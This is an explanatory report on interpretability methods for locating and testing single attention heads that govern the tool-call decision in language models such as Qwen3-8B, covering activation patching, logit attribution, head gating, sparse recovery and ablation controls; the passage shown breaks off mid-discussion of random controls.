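# Identifying and validating single attention heads responsible for tool use in language models

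## What would it mean for one attention head to be responsible for tool use?

A large language model writes text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a special marker) at a time. On its own, it cannot search the web, query a database or save a file. To give it these abilities, developers describe tools in the prompt and train the model to write a short structured instruction, called a tool call, when a request needs a tool. A program outside the model reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. Coding assistants and other AI agents work this way.

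According to *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026), earlier work concentrated on tool selection and accuracy and left open what inside the model drives the decision to call a tool at all. This is a question for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. Researchers in this field often look for a small component responsible for a behaviour. A common candidate is the attention head, one of the parallel units that move information between tokens. A developer who knew that one head was responsible for the decision to call a tool could monitor that head or switch it off. But "one head", "tool use" and "responsible" can each mean several things, so a test of the claim has to define all three.

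### What a layer does and what one head computes

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as a representation of the token, and each layer adds to it twice, once from a set of attention heads that work in parallel and once from a feed-forward block, or MLP. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

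The feed-forward block processes each position separately. Only attention carries information from one position to another, and a mask stops it from reading later positions. The tools' names and descriptions appear well before the model begins its reply, so any information the model uses from them must pass through attention heads, in one step or several. Some heads must therefore matter for tool use, but whether any single head matters enough to be called responsible for it is an empirical question.

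A head begins by multiplying the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for that position. It then compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, by dot product. A softmax function turns the results into weights that sum to one, and the head takes the weighted average of the values. Vaswani and colleagues write this as

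$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the dot products from growing so large that the softmax barely responds to small changes in training.

In the 2017 description, the layer stacks the results of all its heads and multiplies the stack by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut this matrix into blocks, one per head, and get the same answer by letting each head multiply its own result by its own block and adding up the products. This small piece of algebra is the reason that anyone can speak of a single head's contribution. Leaving out scaling and normalisation, the contribution of one head at position $i$ is

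$$h(x)_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j,\qquad A=\text{softmax}\left(x^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that the head at position $i$ gives to position $j$. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine where the head attends, while the value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what it writes from there. These two functions are separable, so we can't infer what a head writes from its attention weights alone. For example, a head might put most of its attention on the name of a tool just before the model replies. With the same attention weights, it could copy that name towards the output, write something that makes a plain-text answer less likely, or write almost nothing useful.

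### Which unit counts as one head

Gong and colleagues experimented mainly on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 36 layers for it, each with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads. That makes 1,152 query heads to search, but only 288 key-value heads. *RateQuant* (2026), a paper on compressing stored keys and values, gives the same key-value count. Researchers usually number layers and heads from zero, so L25H6 is head 6 in layer 25.

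The two counts differ because the model uses grouped-query attention, which divides the query heads into groups that each share one key head and one value head. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues proposed this design in *GQA* (2023) to reduce the data a model must load from memory for each new token. In Qwen3-8B, each group has four query heads. A head's group number is its head number divided by the group size, rounded down, a rule that *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) gives for a related model. By that rule, L25H6 shares its keys and values with heads 4, 5 and 7 of the same layer.

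L25H6 has its own query matrix, the attention pattern that results from it, and its own block of the output matrix. In this report, "one head" means a query head, and an intervention on one head means an intervention on its output, after the weighted average and before the sum. Editing the shared keys or values instead changes the input of four heads at once. Some methods do this on purpose. *Memory Inception* (2026), which steers models by adding entries to their stored keys and values, can select a whole key-value group in Qwen3 models where it would select a single head in others. A result for a whole group is evidence about that group, and attributing it to one head would require a further experiment.

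### The anatomy of a tool call

"Tool use" also covers several steps. One of the coding prompts that Gong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B offers a single tool, which writes a file. The table goes through the prompt in order, then shows a reply in the format it requires. Some parts of the reply may be longer than one token.

| Stretch | Content in the example | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions | A statement that the model may call functions to help with the query | |
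| Tool segment | The name `write_file`, a two-word description, and two required text parameters, `file_path` and `content` | |
| Format template | An instruction to return a JSON object with a name and arguments, between an opening and a closing marker | |
| Request | "Save the function body in solve.py", followed by an unfinished Python function | |
| Start of the reply | A marker for the model's turn and an empty reasoning block | |
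| Output, first token | The marker that opens a tool call | Call decision |
| Output | `{"name": "` | Format |
| Output | `write_file` | Tool choice |
| Output | `", "arguments": {` | Format |
| Output | `solve.py` as the path and the finished code as the content, each with its label | Arguments |
| Output, end | Closing brackets and the closing marker | Format |

Qwen3 models can reason at length before they reply. When a user turns this mode off, the prompt template inserts an empty reasoning block, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes, and the model answers straight after it. The first token it generates therefore shows whether it is making a call. "Decision" here refers only to whether the call-opening marker has the highest logit at that point. In the example, changing "Save" to "Explore" is enough to turn the call into ordinary text.

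The decision token for the call decision is the position where the model predicts the opening marker. The decision token for tool choice comes a little later, where the model predicts the tool's name. A head may be active at only one of these positions. Experiments on prompts with only one tool can find heads that affect whether the model calls it, but not heads that affect which tool the model calls. Gong and colleagues therefore make no claims about tool choice, the validity of the arguments or the completion of the task. The model uses the tool's result later still, when it reads the text returned by the outside program and continues its response.

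Format is the hardest part to separate from the call decision. Gong and colleagues removed parts of the prompt in turn and measured the mean probability of the opening marker. With the full prompt and a neutral verb such as "handle", it was 0.85. Without the format template, it dropped below one in a million. With only the format template, and no role instructions or tool description, it was close to 1, even for verbs that indicate only discussion. The drop without the template is unsurprising, because the prompt then no longer specifies the marker. But it means that an experiment on the call decision could identify a head as a "tool-calling head" when all it does is read the format template.

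### Four meanings of "responsible"

A head is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. Ablation tests this by replacing the head's output with something uninformative, such as zero or an average, and measuring how much the behaviour degrades.

A head is sufficient for tool use if its output brings the behaviour about, but the literature uses "sufficient" in two ways. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a framework, which it traces to work from 2020, where a set of components is sufficient if researchers can remove everything outside the set without much damage. No single head could pass that test, since a model without its other 1,151 heads would hardly produce language. In the weaker and more useful version, researchers run the full model on a prompt that does not lead to a tool call, replace the head's output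 with its output from a prompt that does, and check whether a call follows. Researchers call this kind of swap activation patching.

Both properties come in degrees. Gong and colleagues measure them against the gap between prompts that produce a call and prompts that do not:

$$\text{sufficiency}=\frac{z_{\text{text}+}-z_{\text{text}}}{z_{\text{call}}-z_{\text{text}}},\qquad \text{necessity}=\frac{z_{\text{call}}-z_{\text{call}-}}{z_{\text{call}}-z_{\text{text}}}$$

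Here $z$ is the mean logit of the opening marker, on prompts that lead to a tool call or to plain text. The plus sign marks runs where the experimenter adds the component under test, and the minus sign marks runs where the experimenter removes it. A score of 1 means that the intervention closes the whole gap. In Qwen3-8B the logit averaged 32.28 on call prompts and 25.11 on text prompts. Adding one vector to the residual stream at layer 24 raised the text-prompt average to 32.50, a sufficiency of 1.03, and subtracting it lowered the call-prompt average to 24.80, a necessity of 1.04. These excellent scores are not evidence for any one head, because the vector sums up differences that all the earlier heads and feed-forward blocks have written. The same formulas apply to a single head's output, but one should expect much lower scores.

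A head is specific to tool use to the extent that removing it leaves other abilities intact. Removing a head might stop tool calls because the head serves tool use, or because it helps the model write JSON, copy names exactly or follow instructions of any kind. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring the effect of removal on tasks without tools. How narrow the head's function must be depends on the claim. A head that supports every kind of structured output could still be interesting, but it would be wrong to call it a "tool-use head".

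A head's role is general if it holds on prompts that were not used to find the head, with different wording, different tools and longer conversations. Generality is also usually a matter of degree. The layer-24 vector suppressed every tool call on the held-out coding prompts, but at the same strength it suppressed only 36.7% of the calls in long customer-service conversations with many tools.

None of these properties guarantees the others. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a stress test of claims about head roles, has one such combination in its title. A head that copies tool names could be necessary for valid calls but not specific to tool use. A head could also be sufficient but unnecessary if other heads do the same work when it is removed.

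### Induction heads, and why one head is a strong claim

The best-known precedent for assigning a role to a head is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues define it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends back to the token that followed the current token last time, and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. If "A B" has occurred earlier and the model now reads "A", the head makes "B" more likely. They argued separately for the much broader claim that these heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context, and rated their evidence as causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones. A claim about a tool-use head would also benefit from describing what the head computes separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

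Induction heads also show that a head with a more general role can matter for tool use. To call a tool, a model must reproduce a name such as `write_file` exactly as the prompt gives it. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts, and reports that models without the token-level heads paraphrase where they would otherwise copy verbatim. Since a call with a paraphrased tool name fails, ablating ordinary copying heads would probably damage tool use, and an experimenter who measured only tool use might mistake them for tool-use heads.

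Even an induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer, which copies some information about the previous token into each position. The causal evidence about induction heads also often concerns many heads together. For example, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that ablating just 1% of these heads substantially lowers a model's ability to learn from a few examples.

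If removing a set of ten heads abolishes tool calls, one head might do the work, all ten might share it, or several might each do the same job. Claiming that L25H6 is responsible means ruling out the last two possibilities. Redundancy makes this harder because, as Kadem and Zheng explain, when two components do the same job, removing either has little effect and removing both has a large one, so importance is no longer a property of a single component. Components other than attention heads can also contribute. In the layers where Gong and colleagues saw the call signal grow fastest, the feed-forward blocks supplied 77.7% of it and all the attention heads together supplied 22.3%.

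## How is a candidate head found among a thousand or more?

Qwen3-8B has 1,152 query heads. To find the ones that matter for tool calls, researchers need a metric for the behaviour and a way to estimate how much that metric depends on each head. They largely agree on the metric, but they use several quite different methods to estimate each head's contribution, and these methods can identify different heads in the same model.

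### Contrast pairs, logit differences and flips

The search usually starts with a contrast pair, two prompts that differ in one element and lead to different behaviour. Gong and colleagues changed only the verb of the request, as with "Save" and "Explore" above, and kept the pairs in which this turned a tool call into plain text. By convention, the prompt that produces the behaviour is called "clean" and the other "corrupt", although nothing is wrong with the corrupt prompt. Both prompts have the same role instructions, tool segment and format template, so the comparison filters out heads that process these parts the same way in both runs.

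The two prompts in a pair for tool choice would list the same two tools and differ only in the word of the request that determines which tool to use. The token to score is the first one where the tools' names differ. If the tools are `read_file` and `read_url`, both names may begin with the same token, "read", and its logit would not distinguish between the two tools.

The standard score is the logit difference,

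$$\text{LD}=z_a-z_b$$

where $z_a$ is the logit of the token that the clean prompt produces and $z_b$ is the logit of its competitor. For the call decision, $a$ is the marker that opens a call and $b$ could be the first word of the plain-text answer. A single logit is less informative, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The difference is immune to this, since it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities.

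To compare heads across prompts, researchers express the effect of an intervention as a share of the gap between the two runs:

$$R=\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

This normalised recovery has the same form as the sufficiency score above, with a logit difference in place of a single logit. It can fall below 0 or above 1. A pair with a very small gap can produce a very large value, so averaging the numerator and the denominator over all pairs before dividing is safer.

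The flip rate, a simpler measure, is the share of prompts on which the intervention changes the model's top prediction as intended. It can disagree with the logits because a flip requires crossing a threshold. A head that adds 3 to the logit difference flips a prompt on which plain text leads by 1, but not one on which it leads by 5. In Gong and colleagues' results, adding the tool-call vector raised the marker's logit by about 7 on coding prompts and flipped all of them. In long customer-service conversations, it raised the logit by 19.42 but flipped only 70% of the decisions. These increases are in the marker's logit alone, so the logits of competing tokens may have risen too.

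The logit difference is more useful than the flip rate for ranking heads. Few heads can flip an output alone, so most would tie with a flip rate of zero. But a developer who wants to know whether switching off a head will stop tool calls needs the flip rate.

### Direct logit attribution

The cheapest method uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum. The model computes each token's logit by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector for that token, its unembedding vector $u$. If we ignore the normalisation just before this step, we can do the same with each head's output separately:

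$$\text{DLA}_h=(u_a-u_b)^{\top}h(x)_i$$

Here $h(x)_i$ is the head's output at the decision token $i$. One forward pass scores every head. Subtracting the corrupt-prompt score from the clean-prompt score shows which heads' direct contributions change when the verb changes.

The score covers only the direct path from the head to the output. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) describes three sources of error. The final normalisation rescales every contribution, which changes the sizes of the scores but not the ranking of heads within one prediction. Heads in later layers can amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote, and a cancellation can give the score the wrong sign. A head's output may also favour the answer only after a later feed-forward block transforms it. No linear correction can fix this third error, but a tuned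 lens can partly correct the first two. A tuned lens is a linear map, trained for each layer, that predicts the model's final output from that layer's residual stream.

All of this favours heads in late layers. When Gema and colleagues applied a tuned lens to Gemma-3-27B, most of the high scores stayed in the late layers, but the lens also revealed two heads in layer 11 that the uncorrected score had missed. In tool use, a head that picks up information at the verb's position writes it there, many tokens before the model replies. Other heads must then carry the information to the decision token, so the first head gets no direct credit.

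### Activation patching one head at a time

Activation patching measures each head's total effect. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and stores every head's output, then runs it on a corrupt prompt to get a baseline. The researcher then repeats the corrupt run once for each head, replacing that head's output with its clean output. The head's score is the recovery $R$ in that run.

The number of runs grows with the number of heads. For Qwen3-8B, one pair takes 1,152 patched runs plus two baseline runs. Three hundred pairs, which Gong and colleagues used for their mechanistic analysis, would take about 346,000 runs. Patching a head at all positions also requires prompts of equal length. Patching only the decision token avoids this requirement but misses heads that act at the verb.

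Activation patching goes back at least to work by Vig and colleagues in 2020. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) did what they believed was the first systematic study of how the technique's settings affect its results. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, and the other replaces those tokens with similar ones, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks in the feed-forward layers two to five times as high as replacement did.

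Zhang and Nanda also tried to recover a circuit in GPT-2 small whose heads an earlier study had identified. The circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its patching effect was two standard deviations from the mean. Using the logit difference, they detected only one of the three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, whether they added noise or replaced tokens. With noise, one early head also appeared to harm performance, though the earlier study had shown that it helps. Its normal attention pattern had largely disappeared in the noised runs, which suggests that the noise had broken the mechanism. They therefore recommended replacing tokens. They also preferred the logit difference to probability, because probability can miss heads that work against the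 right answer. When they replaced tokens in this experiment, they detected one of two such heads using probability and both using the logit difference.

These results support swapping the verb in a tool-use prompt over deleting the tool segment or adding noise to it. They also show that a head's absence from a patching result is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. The detection threshold needs care because if the effects of 1,152 heads followed a normal curve, about 52 would lie more than two standard deviations from the mean without being special.

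Heimersheim and Nanda followed in 2024 with *How to use and interpret activation patching*, which Gong and colleagues cite for the method. Later papers have kept the three runs but adapted the scoring. Gong and colleagues count flips to the call-opening marker, which requires no competing token. Gema and colleagues use a logit difference, with the wrong token that has the highest logit in the corrupt run as the competitor. Choosing the competitor this way is convenient for tool calls, where a plain-text answer can begin in many ways.

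### An invented example with four heads

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the two methods can disagree. The clean prompt asks the model to write a function, and the corrupt prompt asks it to discuss one. The logit difference between the call-opening marker and the best text token is 4.0 on the clean prompt and −2.0 on the corrupt prompt, a gap of 6.0.

| Head | Assumed function | Direct score, clean | Direct score, corrupt | Logit difference after patching | Recovery |
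|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, layer 10 | Reads the verb and informs later layers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.55 |
| B, layer 30 | Writes towards the marker when later layers favour a call | 2.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.30 |
| C, layer 33 | Copies the marker from the format template | 3.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 0.00 |
| D, layer 28 | Writes against the marker, more strongly for "discuss" | −0.5 | −1.7 | −0.8 | 0.20 |

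Direct attribution on the clean prompt ranks the heads C, B, A, D, while patching ranks them A, B, D, C. Head C is first in one ranking and last in the other because it supports the marker equally on both prompts. It may well be necessary for a call, but it doesn't contribute to the difference between writing a call and discussing one. Subtracting the corrupt scores from the clean ones would correct this, leaving B with 1.8, D with 1.2 and C with 0. It would still miss the effect of A, which passes entirely through other components.

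The four recoveries add up to 1.05, even though other components also contribute to the gap. Patching A changes the outputs of B and D later in the same run, so the experiment counts part of the effect twice. A head's recovery is therefore not its share of the effect. Only patching A raises the logit difference above zero and so flips the model's output.

### Gradient approximations to patching

A gradient gives an estimate of every head's patching effect at once. If $a_h$ is the output of head $h$, a first-order Taylor expansion around the corrupt run gives

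$$\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}\approx\left(a_h^{\text{clean}}-a_h^{\text{corrupt}}\right)^{\top}\left.\frac{\partial\,\text{LD}}{\partial a_h}\right|_{\text{corrupt}}$$

The bracketed term is the change patching would make to the head's output. The gradient measures how sensitive the logit difference is to small changes in that output, including their effects through later layers. Each pair needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many heads the model has. Three hundred pairs would take 600 forward and 300 backward passes, a tiny fraction of the compute needed for exact patching. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions one method in this family, edge attribution patching (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024).

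The approximation assumes that the effect of a change grows in proportion to its size. Attention often breaks this assumption. Suppose that a later head gives the verb almost no attention in the corrupt run. A small change in what an earlier head writes at the verb's position hardly affects the softmax, so the gradient is close to zero, but the full change might draw most of the later head's attention to the verb. The estimate would then miss the earlier head, even though it is important. The estimate can also exaggerate an effect that levels off as the change grows. A reasonable compromise is to make a generous shortlist with gradients and then patch the shortlisted heads exactly.

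### Scoring what a head writes from one stretch of the prompt

Direct attribution gives a head one number for everything it reads. Gema and colleagues' method, LOCOS, splits that number by the position the information came from. The contribution that a head brings from position $j$ to the logit of the answer token $y$ is

$$\phi_j=A_{ij}\,u_y^{\top}W_O W_V x_j$$

This is high only if the head attends to the position and what it writes from there favours the answer. The method then compares the stretch that contains the relevant information, the "needle", with the rest of the context:

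$$S_h=\sum_{j\in\text{needle}}\phi_j-\frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\notin\text{needle}}\phi_j$$

where $n$ is the needle's length and $N$ is the length of the whole context. The fraction scales the rest of the context down to the size of the needle. LOCOS averages the score over all the steps at which the model produces a correct answer token, using one forward pass per trial and no corrupt prompt.

Gema and colleagues developed LOCOS for questions whose answer is not a copy of the words that matter. In their example, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower", but its output pushes the model towards "Yuki", the name the question asks for. An older score by Wenhao Wu and colleagues would miss this head because it counts only cases where the token a head attends to most is the token the model generates. To compare the two methods, Gema and colleagues disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing their queries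 with a fixed average, so that the heads' attention no longer depended on what they were searching for in the text. They then measured how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones on 800 held-out trials. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with no heads disabled. Disabling the top five LOCOS heads lowered this to 0.321, and disabling the top 50 lowered it to 0.000. The score was still 0.292 after disabling 50 heads from the older method, and it never fell below 0.358 with random heads.

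Disabling 50 heads with strongly negative scores left performance close to the baseline, even though these heads also write towards the answer, mostly from outside the needle. This suggests the result is not circular, as it would be if removing any heads that write towards the answer made the answer less likely. The benefit of looking at what a head writes varied by model. Disabling heads chosen by attention alone did less damage than disabling those chosen by LOCOS on Qwen3-8B, where performance fell to 0.148 with 50 heads disabled, but more damage on Gemma-3-27B.

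This is good evidence about groups of heads but much weaker evidence about any single head. Gema and colleagues also patched heads one at a time. The top ten heads by patching and the top ten by LOCOS had only two heads in common on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. They conclude that their top heads have a causal effect as a group but may not matter individually.

Applying LOCOS to tool use requires choosing a needle. For tool choice, the obvious needle is the correct tool's segment, with the other segments as part of the background. For the call decision, the needle could be the format template, where the opening marker appears, but the search would then probably favour heads like C in the example.

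### Learned gates over all heads

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) searches all heads together. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, freezes the model's weights, and adjusts the gates by gradient descent so that the model predicts the correct text as well as possible. It needs no contrast pairs and learns only one parameter per head, so a fit takes minutes even on models with billions of parameters.

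A gate near 1 is ambiguous, however. The head may help with the task, or it may do nothing, in which case the optimiser has no reason to move its gate. Nam and colleagues resolve this by adding a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(G)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)-\lambda\sum_h\sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term rewards correct predictions $y$ for prompts $x$. The second uses $\sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the sigmoid function, clipped so that it can't dominate. A positive $\lambda$ pushes gates towards 1 and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them towards 0. Fitting starts without the second term, then continues from the same point twice, once with a positive $\lambda$ to give the gates $G^+$ and once with a negative $\lambda$ to give $G^-$.

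| Label | Gate under pressure to keep heads, $G^+$ | Gate under pressure to remove heads, $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1-G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ |

They tested the method on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks in mathematics, syntax and commonsense reasoning. Consistent with their labels, switching off facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, switching off interfering heads made it more likely, and switching off irrelevant heads left its likelihood about the same. With a cut-off of 0.5, 52.6% of heads facilitated mathematics, compared with 25.6% for syntax and 27.4% for commonsense reasoning.

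The labels were much less stable than one would expect from these averages. Nam and colleagues repeated each fit with ten random seeds. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 68.5% of heads facilitated the syntax task in at least one run, but only 1.4% did so in every run. For mathematics, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. They attribute this to the model having several overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, with each fit settling on one set. A head that looks essential in one run may therefore belong to a set the model could do without.

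Nam and colleagues consider patching more precise and gating more sensitive. In an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, the heads identified by patching had significantly higher facilitation scores than the others, but the researchers used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits for this comparison. A single fit is therefore a poor basis for identifying a tool-use head.

If the target text is an entire tool call, the fit will also reward heads that close brackets or copy file paths. Restricting the target to the opening marker or the tool's name would better isolate the heads responsible for tool use. Nam and colleagues also offer a contrastive version, which fits gates to preserve one variant of a task and destroy another. In one test, they fitted gates to preserve learning from examples and destroy instruction following. On a held-out task, giving the plural of a word,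 accuracy fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. The reverse fit worked less well, since accuracy with instructions dropped to 21% when it was supposed to be preserved. Gates could similarly be fitted to remove tool calls while preserving other structured output.

### Random masks and sparse recovery

The most direct search would remove each head in turn and measure the drop in performance. Bair and colleagues do this more cheaply by switching off random groups of heads and working out afterwards which members were to blame. For each of $M$ random masks, they set the selected heads' outputs to zero and record the model's accuracy. They then fit

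$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_x\frac{1}{2M}\lVert y-(\beta_0+\Phi x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert x\rVert_1$$

Here $y$ holds the accuracies, and $\Phi$ has a 1 wherever a mask removes a head and a 0 elsewhere. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the baseline accuracy, and $x$ is the estimated effect of removing each head. The last term, the Lasso penalty, pulls most effects to zero. The heads with the most negative effects are the candidates. The method assumes that only a few heads matter for the task and that the effects of removing them roughly add up. If both hold, the number of measurements needed grows with $k\log(N/k)$ for $k$ important heads among $N$, instead of with $N$.

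On Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, a greedy search removed the head whose removal did the most damage, tested all the others again, and repeated this until it had removed five. The search took 5,120 evaluations. Removing those five heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 55.4 percentage points. Removing five heads chosen using 100 random masks lowered it by 48.4 points, but lowered the average score on four general benchmarks by only 1.1. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points. Across the six Llama and Qwen models tested, the average drop in GSM8K accuracy after removing five selected heads ranged from 22.8 to 60.5 points.

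How much depends on one head varies widely between abilities. These are their scores for Llama 3.1 8B, with swearing measured relative to the intact model:

| Task | Intact model | Top head removed | Top five heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 78.5 | 50.4 | 30.1 |
| Writing code | 58.4 | 57.0 | 42.4 |
| Swearing on request | 100.0 | 18.2 | 14.6 |
| Rhyming | 65.5 | 46.9 | 31.0 |

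So a single head can account for most of a narrow behaviour. Of these tasks, writing code is probably the closest to producing a tool call, and the top head alone has little effect on it.

The method's weakness is that its list of heads can be unreliable. In the mathematics search on Llama 3.1 8B, each mask removed about 2% of the heads, so 100 masks removed each head only about twice, each time with some 20 others. A harmless head can look important because it shared a mask with an important one. Bair and colleagues tested the method by treating the ranking from removing heads one at a time as correct. They found that 100 masks recovered on average half of the top two heads and a third of the top five, while 300 masks recovered about two thirds of the top two and just over half of the top five. The two mathematics heads that account for most of the loss, L16H21 and L15H13, are more credible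 than the rest of the list because an earlier study of arithmetic had found them independently.

The searches also kept returning the same few heads for unrelated tasks. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and filter them out of their task-specific results. All three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models had universal heads, in the first or second layer. Removing L1H29 from Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by 81.3 points in mathematics, 63.4 in code and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. The model began to repeat itself and answered many coding problems with the same function for testing whether a number is prime. A universal head would rank near the top of any search that scored only successful tool calls, because a model that can't write coherent text can't write a valid call.

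Filtering these out doesn't remove every misleading candidate. In the two smaller Llama models, Bair and colleagues found heads whose removal reduced scores to about chance on both a test of hazardous knowledge and a broad test of academic subjects. Scores on other general benchmarks were unaffected. The two tests cover different knowledge but share a very similar multiple-choice format, which suggests that the heads are involved in handling the format rather than the subject. A similar check for tool use would be to run the same search on a task that requires JSON output but offers no tools, and see whether it finds the same heads.

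## Does removing the head do more harm than removing a random one?

Every search method ranks the heads, and one will come first whether or not the model needs it for tool calls. Ablation directly tests whether the model needs that head. But removing almost any head can do some harm, so a drop in the call rate means little unless we know how much removing other heads lowers it.

### Four ways to remove a head

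An intervention on one head has to act before the layer's output matrix adds the heads together. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), an audit of head ablation in GPT-2 small, points out that a natural way to write the code gets this wrong by zeroing part of the attention block's final output. The matrix has already mixed the heads by then, so the code removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), which compares heads with data on human brain activity, instead zeroes each head's slice of the input to the output matrix. It also checks the code by testing that rankings that remove heads in different orders all give the same result once every head is gone.

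There are several options for what to put in place of the head's output. If $h(x)_i$ is the output at position $i$ on prompt $x$, and $D$ is a reference set of prompts, the replacement $\tilde h$ is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{zero:}\quad & \tilde h(x)_i=0\\
\text{mean:}\quad & \tilde h(x)_i=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x'\in D}h(x')_i\\
\text{resampling:}\quad & \tilde h(x)_i=h(x')_i,\quad x'\text{ drawn at random from }D\\
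\text{pattern-preserving:}\quad & \tilde h(x)_i=0,\quad A^{g}=A^{g}_{\text{intact}}(x)\text{ for every head }g
\end{aligned}$$

Zero ablation removes the head's entire output, as a developer would to switch the head off. The later layers did not encounter a zero from this head in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input. Mean ablation removes only the part of the output that varies between prompts. Kadem and Zheng note that this reduces the risk of unusual activations but does not eliminate it. Resampling replaces the output with one the head actually produced on a different prompt.

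Pattern-preserving ablation takes two runs. The first records the attention weights of all heads in the intact model. The second zeroes the head's output while holding the attention weights at their recorded values, so the result excludes any effect the head has by changing where later heads attend.

These differences can change which head ranks first. In this invented example, the logit difference between the call-opening marker and the best text token is 4.0 on call prompts. The reference set is half call prompts and half text prompts, but resampling draws only from the text prompts. The table shows how far the logit difference falls on call prompts.

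| Head | Assumed function | Zero | Mean | Resampling | Pattern-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Adds 3.0 on every prompt | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| F | Adds 2.0 on call prompts, subtracts 2.0 on text prompts | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| G | Helps later heads find the verb | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

Head E ranks first under zero and pattern-preserving ablation and last under mean ablation and resampling. It supports the marker regardless of the request, like the head that copied from the format template in the earlier example. Head F ranks first under mean ablation and resampling because its output depends on the request. Resampling doubles its score because the replacement pushes the model toward plain text instead of being neutral. Head G's effect disappears under pattern-preserving ablation because the head only changes where other heads attend.

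The choice of reference set matters as much as the method. If we averaged over call prompts only, the replacement for head F would be 2.0, the same as its normal contribution, and we would wrongly conclude from mean ablation that the head does nothing. For the call decision, a balanced set of call and text prompts is a sensible default.

Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. Bair and colleagues used both to remove the top five mathematics heads from Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, and general performance fell by 1.0 point with either. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, chose zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test because mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another in preliminary tests. Zero ablation is reasonable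 for testing what happens when the heads are switched off completely. But choosing the method that separates the groups best also favours a positive result, unless the choice and the final test use different data.

Other methods edit the attention weights and leave the value and output matrices unchanged. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) replaced attention patterns with uniform ones, then with the average pattern over a dataset, and found the same trend with both. This tests whether it matters where the head attends, so a head that writes something useful from almost any position would still work after the edit.

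### What a control should match

A random control removes a randomly chosen head, or a random set of the same size, in the same way as the candidate. If this does as much damage as removing the candidate, the result shows only that the model is sensitive to losing heads. If it does much less, that sensitivity is no longer a good explanation for the candidate's effect.

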